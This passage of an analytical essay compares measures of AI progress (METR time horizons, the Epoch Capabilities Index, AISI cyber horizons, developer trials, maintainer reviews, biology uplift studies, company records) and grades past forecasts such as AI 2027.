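WeirdML V2, the exception, gives an AI system five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions. If so, the speed-up is partly specific to the kinds of task that developers train for. However, the WeirdML V2 series has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so it could easily fail to show a change of pace.

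The ECI and METR's horizons could also share an error. The appendix to the paper by Ho and colleagues lists 39 benchmarks with their release dates. Seventeen are from 2023 or earlier, and the other 22 appeared after the bend, the first three days later. Many of the new ones test programming, mathematics or the use of tools. If AI systems improved fastest at such work, a score that increasingly relies on it would speed up even if progress across all the benchmarks' subjects had not. Removing benchmarks at random can't rule this out, because every random selection keeps roughly the same mix of old and new.

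METR's scale also combines two sets of tasks, 66 short ones and a separate set of longer ones. Small differences in ability may matter more on the longer tasks, because an AI system has to get many steps right in a row. If so, steady improvement would look like a speed-up once the best systems had mastered the short tasks. The speed-up may still be real, but both series could show one for reasons that have more to do with the tests than with AI.

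### Time horizons for cyberattacks

A better check would use new tasks and new human times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built such a check for cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained tasks in which an AI system must find and exploit weaknesses in a target, for instance by taking a program apart to see how it works. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at 80% reliability and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments that the system reads and writes). Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

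In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, repeats that figure without adding independent evidence. By February 2026, AISI's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one AI system is left out.

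Two later AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new trend. This is hard to settle with AISI's tasks, because only six take people eight hours or more and none takes longer than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

The token limit introduces a bias that changes over time. AISI keeps the limit fixed so that results from different years stay comparable, and says that without it success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. But recent AI systems gain more from a higher limit than older ones do, so the fixed limit lowers the newest systems' results most. This would make the measured doubling time too long.

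AISI adds that its results are close to METR's. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's horizons, or four months with Mythos Preview included. Its calculation lets readers compare METR's data with the cyber data at the same reliability and over nearly the same period. But the calculation reuses METR's data, so counting METR's trend, AISI's refit of it and AISI's cyber trend as three sources would count METR twice.

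Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate study of cyberattacks with METR's method and ten security professionals. As The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports, horizons at 50% reliability doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Set side by side, the estimates are:

| Source | Tasks and period | Doubling time | What comes from METR |
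|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software, 50% reliability, since 2024 | 2.9 months (89 days) | Everything |
| AISI, refit | The same kind of tasks, 80% reliability, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | All the data |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, mainly since 2023 | 4 to 5 months | The conversion into hours |
| AISI, cyber | Cyberattacks, 80% reliability, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | The general method |
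| Lyptus Research | Cyberattacks, 50% reliability, since 2024 | 5.7 months | The method |

The two cyber studies support the claim that horizons double every few months, but not the specific figure of 89 days. Doubling every 89 days would increase horizons 17-fold in a year, while the cyber trends imply growth of between four-fold and six-fold. AI may be improving at cyberattacks at a different pace than at METR's other tasks. But the doubling times in the refit and METR's January table also differ by more than a month, though both use METR's horizons, so how well AISI and METR agree depends on which of METR's figures is used.

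### Straight line or exponential curve

Plotted against time, the ECI rises in nearly a straight line, with the bend in 2024, while time horizons shoot upwards. People draw very different conclusions from the two charts, but the formula that links them shows that they are compatible. Adding a fixed amount to capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Epoch AI publishes data on both scales, along with the average score on METR's tasks:

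| AI system | Released | ECI | Average score on METR's tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 36% | 5.4 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 49% | 22 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 65% | 91 minutes |

The steps to o1-preview and to o3 each multiply the horizon by about 4.1. The first step adds 9 points on the ECI and 13 in average score, and the second adds 12 and 16. In minutes, however, the second step is four times as large as the first. It is therefore unclear whether o3 was a slightly bigger advance than o1-preview or a much bigger one.

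Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a jump of 10 points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index draws on far more varied data than METR's time horizons. The reader thinks that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely to show it as linear than the logarithm of the time horizon is.

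The equal steps depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumed. With that curve and a slope of 1, an AI system gains one unit when its score rises from 50% to 73%, another when it reaches 88%, and a third at 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well. On that line, the rise from 88% to 95% counts for less than a third as much as the rise from 50% to 73%. The same scores would then imply different gains for each new AI system.

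Hours are more plausibly a real scale, because they have a true zero and two hours of work is twice as much as one to anyone who pays for it. But treating hours as a measure of ability gives odd results. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and its January estimate for Opus 4.5, released about three months earlier, is 5 hours and 20 minutes. If ability is proportional to hours, the gain of 6 hours and 40 minutes between the two models was larger than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

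The exponential trend may also reflect how the time people need grows with difficulty. A slightly harder problem often takes a person several times as long. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, AI systems that improve at a steady pace will show exponential growth when measured in human hours.

Neither scale is more correct than the other. Test results can show that one AI system is better than another, but they are consistent with any stretching of the scale that keeps the systems in the same order. Saying how much better requires an assumption about the scale. The 2024 speed-up in the ECI depends on such an assumption, because compressing the scale above GPT-4's level by nearly half would turn the two lines into one.

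Forecasts of dates are less affected by this problem. To predict when AI systems will do month-long tasks, a forecaster needs a measure in hours, and the logarithm is only a convenient way to draw the line. A forecaster who uses the ECI instead has to convert it into hours, and so depends on METR again. When comparing two trends, checking whether AI systems reach a given level in the same order and on similar dates is safer than checking whether the two charts have the same shape.

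### When indices share their errors

Agreement between several trends is a reason for confidence to the extent that the methods behind them are independent. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and forecast models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AI that can do most economically valuable work. They write that this consistency across independent methods "strengthens the signal", though they warn that all the methods have significant limitations. But survey respondents and traders in prediction markets can read the same benchmark charts, so their forecasts may not be fully independent.

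Benchmark indices agree partly because AI systems that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed AI systems' scores on 29 benchmarks and found that all 29 contribute positively to the main component. The second component separates tests of agentic tasks from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Two indices built from different selections of such benchmarks will therefore tend to rank AI systems similarly, whether or not either ranking matches performance in real work.

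How much is agreement worth if two indices share half their error? Suppose each estimates that horizons double three times a year, with a typical error of one doubling a year, and that half of the error variance is common to both. The typical error of the average of *n* such indices is

$$\sqrt{0.5 + \frac{0.5}{n}}$$

since averaging reduces only the half that differs between them. For two fully independent indices it would be 1/√2. The results are:

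| Evidence | Typical error of the average | 95% range, doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index | 1.00 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 2.4 to 11.5 months |
| Two independent indices | 0.71 | 1.6 to 4.4 | 2.7 to 7.4 months |
| Two that share half their error | 0.87 | 1.3 to 4.7 | 2.6 to 9.2 months |
| Ten that share half their error | 0.74 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.7 to 7.8 months |

A second independent index cuts the typical error by 29%, but one that shares half its error with the first cuts it by only 13%. Even an unlimited number of indices that share half their error could do no better than two independent ones. Close agreement is a poor sign of independence, because shared error brings the estimates closer together. The typical gap between two estimates would be 1.4 doublings a year if their errors were independent, but only 1.0 if they shared half.

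The same reasoning applies to the speed-up. Ho and colleagues found a 38% rate of false alarms in their simulations. If their procedure always detects a real acceleration, someone who started at even odds should be 72% confident after one index shows a speed-up. A speed-up in a second, independent index with the same false-alarm rate would raise that to 87%. If the two indices' false alarms had a correlation of one half, it would rise only to 79%.

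The half is an invented figure, and the real share could be smaller or larger. One shared source of error is that METR and AISI both rely mainly on estimates of how long their longest tasks take people. If experts tend to overestimate long tasks, both trends are too steep. Another is that all these tests measure the same AI systems, which developers train hardest on work that a program can score. More benchmarks of such work would narrow the statistical range without fixing either problem.

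## Comparing test scores with real work

The trends compared so far come from automatically scored tests. Employers and users care whether the work is good enough to use and whether it saves time. Researchers have measured both with experiments and records of ordinary work, and AI systems nearly always look weaker on these measures than on tests. By Dee's identity, we can't tell from the size of the gap which measurement is off. A forecaster also needs to know whether the gap is constant, which only moves the forecast date later, or growing, which means the measured trend is too steep.

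### Developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment, now mostly of historical interest, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers chose 246 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

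The developers misjudged their own speed by about 39 percentage points. A survey of them would have had a bias twice as large as the actual effect, so self-reports are a poor reference here.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

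The change between the trials is the relevant figure for a trend. Tasks with AI took 1.19 times as long as tasks without it in the first trial and 0.82 times as long in the second, a fall of about 31%. If we treat the two results as independent, the uncertainty range for that fall is about 5% to 50%. The range doesn't account for a larger problem, that the developers had become choosier about which tasks they would do without AI.

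Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part at all, perhaps also because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

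This kind of bias grows with the time savings the trial is supposed to measure. Suppose that one year AI saves 10% of the time on every task, and developers submit all their tasks. The next year, it still saves 10% on half of the tasks but saves 50% on the other half, which developers withhold. The average saving has tripled to 30%, but the trial measures 10% both times. Anyone who checked test scores against the trial would wrongly conclude that their rise reflected no improvement in real work.

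METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and designs that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Experiments that grade finished code don't depend on anyone's willingness to work without AI. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two of the projects in the first trial. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers (the people who decide what goes into the code) 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. Missing tests or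 documentation and bad formatting were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's usual tasks, so a 38% success rate on 1.3-hour issues is roughly as expected. Real issues were apparently no harder than test tasks when a program scored both. The gap between test scores and real work appeared only when people did the scoring.

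METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 42 minutes to fix one of the agent's submissions, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Both are well below the 78 minutes the maintainers had needed to do the work from scratch. If these estimates are anywhere near right, flawed code can't be the only reason AI slowed developers down, and much of the time presumably went into prompting, waiting and reading.

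Four passing submissions is also a very small sample. If maintainers accepted half of all passing code, they would still reject all four one time in 16.

A larger study did find a rate of about half. In March, METR (2026) published reviews by four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers read 296 patches by five AI systems, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests, and said whether they would merge them. They also read 47 patches by people, without being told which patches were by people and which by AI. The projects had already merged all 47, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each AI system's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a system with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

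After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 points lower than the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged. METR doesn't conclude that the AI systems could not have done better, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the complaints about style.

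### A gap in level and a gap in growth

The same reviews cover AI systems released between mid-2024 and September 2025, so METR could test whether the gap was widening. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only systems that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened in two of the three projects and appeared to narrow in the third, scikit-learn.

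The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance may have widened partly because test scores rose. METR's figures with and without the 68% adjustment imply that test scores averaged about 58% and rose by about 28 points a year, while adjusted acceptance averaged about 33% and rose by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted 58% of passing patches, the gap would have been 42% of the test score and would have widened by about 12 points a year as scores rose. That is slightly more than METR found, so there is no sign here that passing code was getting worse. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests can't detect.

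Whether a gap is constant therefore depends on the scale. In this invented example, maintainers accept exactly half of the passing patches in both years:

| | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first year | 40% | 20% |
| Success in the second year | 80% | 40% |
| Gain in points | 40 | 20 |
| Growth in success rate | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Growth in time horizon, with a slope of 0.6 | about 20-fold | about 5-fold |

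A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons needs a gap that is constant on that scale, meaning that the horizon on tests is always the same multiple *k* of the horizon in real work. With a doubling time of *d*, real work then reaches any given level *d* × log₂ *k* later than the tests do. If *k* itself doubles every *g* days, the true doubling time is longer:

$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{real}}} = \frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{g}$$

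METR converted its results into time horizons, which gives five estimates of *k*:

| AI system | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 to 7 |

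If *k* were always 6, real work would lag the tests by 2.6 doublings. That is about 230 days if the doubling time is 89 days, or about 535 days if it is 207 days. Most forecasts of month-long tasks could still hold with such a delay.

But *k* may have grown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about 15 months apart, and between them the horizon by tests grew 12.5-fold and the horizon by maintainers fourfold, giving doubling times of 4.1 and 7.5 months. If this difference is real, METR's trend is far too steep. But GPT-5, released less than two months before Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the same two-minute horizon by maintainers as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which implies no growth. SWE-bench Verified has too narrow a range of task lengths to give good estimates of these horizons, and METR's confidence interval for the difference between the doubling times is more than 13 years wide. METR treats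 only the gap in level as established.

### Research projects

AI research is the kind of work that matters most to many forecasts, because AI systems that did it well could speed up their own development. Much of it can't be graded automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got around this by giving an agent research questions from unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

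They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and a separate allowance for experiments. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median guess was 30%.

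The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck in errors. But they showed poor judgment. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring ideas and settled on a method after five. Another AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

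METR's trend predicts much the same result, so this doesn't refute it. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours, gives a success rate of about 17% on tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). At that rate, two attempts would both fail 69% of the time. Opus 4.8 is newer, but if its horizon were twice as long, the chance of two failures would still be 58%. The calculation extends METR's curve far beyond its longest tasks, and conference reviewers may apply a stricter standard than METR's scoring programs. Still, two rejections of month-long projects can't show that test scores overstate what AI systems can do.

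These results also can't be used to measure growth, since they come from a single summer. Researchers could build a series by repeating the exercise with new unpublished papers every year, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer AI systems on a larger set. Any repeat should first address possible grader bias, since the graders knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. METR's maintainers, by contrast, weren't told which patches came from AI.

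### Biology on a screen and in the laboratory

Outside software, the sharpest contrast comes from two studies of people with little experience of biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 such people hard biology problems to solve at a computer. By their measure, those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where experts had also been scored.

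In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people finished for the trial to measure the size of the effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some secondary results favoured AI. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. An analysis of all the tasks pooled together, devised after the trial, gives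 a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The two studies could both be right, because on-screen questions test knowledge that a person can put into words, while laboratory work also takes manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. People also used AI less effectively than they could have. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI systems working alone often did better than novices who were using them, and in the laboratory, heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful than light users. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it raised their estimates of how much it would have helped them.

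The gap between these studies thus reflects the limits of both the AI systems and their users, which may change at different speeds. Both studies used AI systems from 2025, mostly from the first half, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

### Records of ordinary work

Company records can contain the same measurement repeated over years, which most experiments lack. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the head of technology set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer merged per month. By April 2026 active developers were submitting 44.3 a month on average, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

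He and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with coworkers who hadn't yet started using AI, give average effects of about 1.14-fold and 1.18-fold, though the researchers think these methods miss much of an effect that builds up over time.

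The effect seemed to grow over time. Developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, and 1.99 times after nine months. This growth could reflect better AI or more practice, because the developers were gaining experience in the same months in which Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. To test whether they could separate the two, He et al. added a fake release in August 2025, a month before the first real one. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The data show that people produced more with AI, but not how much of the growth came from better AI.

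Developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for the pull request count, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But people checked less of the work, so "merged" did not mean quite the same thing as it had in 2024. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that had to be reversed later stayed low and flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality.

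Public code shows a similar shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organisations. Where there was no trace of AI, people consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests. The share fell below 30% for the developers whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators. People already reviewed only about 50% of these developers' pull requests in early 2024, before any of the signs appeared, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

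Falling standards of code review would make measures of real work overstate AI ability, although the usual worry is that these measures lag behind it. If code becomes easier to merge every year, the amount of merged code will rise faster than the quality of the work justifies, and a forecaster who uses it as a reference will underestimate how much test scores exaggerate AI ability.

### Code written and software released

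The result also depends on which stage of the work is measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with records of their AI use. The number of commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But with autonomous agents, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use.

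Their explanation is that releasing software also takes human work, such as deciding what to build and checking it, which AI speeds up much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. A simple version with equal weights, chosen here for illustration, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

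where *Y* is output, *A* is the work that AI speeds up and *H* is the human work. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If all three start at 1 and *H* doesn't change, the formula gives:

| Work that AI speeds up (*A*) | Output (*Y*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2.8, the rise in commits | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 |

Once *A* has nearly tripled, further growth hardly affects output. Releases would look flat whether AI ability had stalled or was still doubling every few months, so they can't be used to check how fast time horizons are growing. They are still the better measure for forecasting how much software people will get. The flat stretch may not last. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers expect AI to relieve the human bottlenecks as it improves, and releases could then rise quickly even if AI ability grew no faster than before.

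Estimates of the amount of code also vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It attributes 29% of new Python functions in the United States to AI, but an increase of only 3.6% in quarterly output. This is compatible with the 180% figure, which describes developers who took up each generation of tools. But a forecaster could choose a reference almost anywhere between 3.6% and 180%, and the correction would vary greatly with that choice.

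### The AI companies' own records

AI companies hold records that come closer to what forecasters need. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks, which Naam compared with METR's chart, describe real work at two dates and sort it by how long it would take a person. We can turn them into rough time horizons by drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month, placing each at the geometric middle of its range of lengths:

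| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |

The implied horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. If the curve has the same slope in both months, the doubling time is about three and a half months. With only two points per curve, neither estimate is precise, but both are roughly in line with the trends from separate tests.

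The level is much lower on OpenAI's research tasks than on METR's. The best AI systems passed 2.2 hours on METR's tasks between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, so results on OpenAI's tasks lag by roughly 11 to 18 months. OpenAI's figures therefore support Naam's criticism that METR's chart overstates the level of real research ability, but they give little reason to think that this ability is growing much more slowly than test results.

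To produce these figures, OpenAI decided which tasks to count, how long a person would have needed, and whether the agent had succeeded. Outsiders can't repeat any of these steps, and small changes in how OpenAI made these decisions could produce a trend. If graders became more lenient between March and October, the recorded success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If staff kept finding harder tasks for better agents, the figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI also sells the AI systems it is grading and chooses what to publish. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller AI system and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page document on the release doesn't mention this contribution.

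Outsiders help only if they can report what they see, and Anthropic's redactions largely prevented that in METR's assessment. For OpenAI's series, outsiders could grade a random sample of tasks from each month, and prediction-powered inference would combine their grades with the company's. With 50 tasks from each date and the level of disagreement assumed in the earlier example, they could measure a change in OpenAI's leniency to within about 16 points, which would be enough to tell whether lenient grading explains the whole 23-point rise on the shorter tasks.

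## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

Comparing past forecasts with what happened can help a forecaster judge whether a trend will continue, which even a perfect measure of real work couldn't show. If the errors follow a pattern, the forecaster can correct new forecasts by the same amount. Weather services do this every day with model output statistics (MOS). AI forecasters have far fewer past forecasts to learn from, and they often disagree about what happened.

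### Fitting old data and predicting new data

A curve can fit past results perfectly and still predict badly. METR's January table gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 214 for GPT-5 (August) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November). A parabola through the logarithms of these values fits all three exactly. Extended ten weeks to the release of Opus 4.6, it predicts 344 minutes, but METR measured 719. The parabola also peaks a few days before that release, which implies that AI systems will get steadily worse from then on. A straight line misses the three points by 7 to 16%, but its prediction for Opus 4.6 is much closer, at 561 minutes.

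The parabola has enough free coefficients to fit the noise in the data. A forecaster who tries many curves and keeps the best one can also end up fitting noise, even if each curve is simple. In his self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) describes learning this from automated trading. Six or seven times he built a strategy that was extremely profitable on past prices, and each time the profits collapsed when he tested it properly. He argues that the best-known AI forecasts have the same weakness, because they extend a curve fitted to one period and report an uncertainty range that ignores how many other curves the forecasters could have chosen.

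Saks's main remedy is walk-forward validation. The tester reconstructs a forecast using only what was known when it was published, then scores it against what has happened since. Saks thinks METR's re-test of AI systems on a larger set of tasks is the closest AI forecasting has come to such a check, but he points out that it tested METR's measurements, not the extrapolation to longer tasks.

Saks admits that statistical methods from finance can't simply be applied to AI forecasts. They assume independent results from a process that doesn't change, and they require knowing how many alternatives the forecaster tried, which few forecasters disclose. Saks also predicted that his method would widen the range of one well-known AI forecast at least 2.3-fold, but the range widened only 1.285-fold.

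### Correcting METR's trend by its first miss

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 had started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes and assumed it would double every 207 days, as METR's trend implied. GPT-5 came out 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so by our calculation the forecast for it would have been 60 × 2^(164/207), or about 104 minutes. METR measured 214 minutes, 2.06 times the forecast.

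The forecaster can learn two different lessons from this miss. If the line is always too low by the same factor, every later forecast should be multiplied by 2.06. If the growth rate is wrong, the forecaster should instead redraw the line through both measured values, which gives a doubling time of 89 days. In minutes, the results are:

| AI system | 207-day line | METR's measurement | Measured ÷ forecast | Line times 2.06 | Redrawn line |
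|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 104 | 214 | 2.06 | 214 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 320 | 2.14 | 308 | 498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 191 | 719 | 3.76 | 394 | 878 |

The constant factor is almost exactly right for Opus 4.5 but predicts little more than half the measured horizon of Opus 4.6. The redrawn line is too high both times, though it comes closer for Opus 4.6. In August 2025, the forecaster couldn't tell from one miss whether the line started too low or rose too slowly, and so had no basis for choosing between the two corrections. Even in November, the constant factor would have looked like the right choice.

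The original line's error grew from 2.06-fold to 3.76-fold in six months, so it wasn't a constant bias. The measurements are so uncertain that it's hard to say how much of that growth is real. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which excludes the uncorrected forecast of 3.2 hours but includes both corrected forecasts, 6.6 and 14.6 hours. The measurement is therefore evidence against the original line, but it doesn't show which correction is better.

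The single starting point is also noisy. Correcting the forecasts by a constant factor amounts to restarting the line from GPT-5, so an error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes would cancel out, but an error in GPT-5's 214 minutes would carry over in full. The first three measurements also predate METR's fix of March 2026, while the 719-minute measurement came after it. If the fix lowered GPT-5's horizon by 10%, for instance, the corrected forecast for Opus 4.6 would fall from 394 to about 354 minutes and miss by more.

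All four measurements come from the same set of tasks, so comparing them can't reveal an error in the tasks. When METR roughly allowed for errors in human times, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 458 minutes. The forecast of 394 minutes is only 14% below that, so most of the drift disappears. The result also depends on the reliability level chosen. On METR's older tasks, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes, about the same as earlier AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A forecaster extrapolating 80% horizons would have seen little progress in that release, even though it set a record at 50%.

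### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measured quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, so ten months of predicted progress took about 15. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

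The results varied a lot between quantities. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, the predicted month.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged over categories to keep them from dominating. The individual predictions give a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, they would occur between about May 2027 and July 2028.

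The AI Futures Project's forecast of time horizons was either about right or roughly 50% too fast, depending on which trajectory counts as the forecast. Progress in METR's 80% time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the AI 2027 scenario. It was 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on the published graph, which the group says contained an error. Forecasters need an unambiguous record of what they predicted if they want to learn from past misses.

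Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software research, received the lowest grade, 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had changed its mind about how large uplift was at the start, not how fast it was growing. The group had compared its new estimate for February 2026 with an old, unrevised one for April 2025. Dee's reasoning about satellites implies that part of this "forecast error" is a measurement error in the starting value, and that adjusting the growth forecast for it would be a mistake.

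*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review of similar evidence, was more favourable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that events were about a month behind the forecast. But August was only four to five months after publication, so a month's delay means that events moved at about 80 to 83% of the predicted pace, close to the highest of the authors' own figures.

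### Errors in both directions

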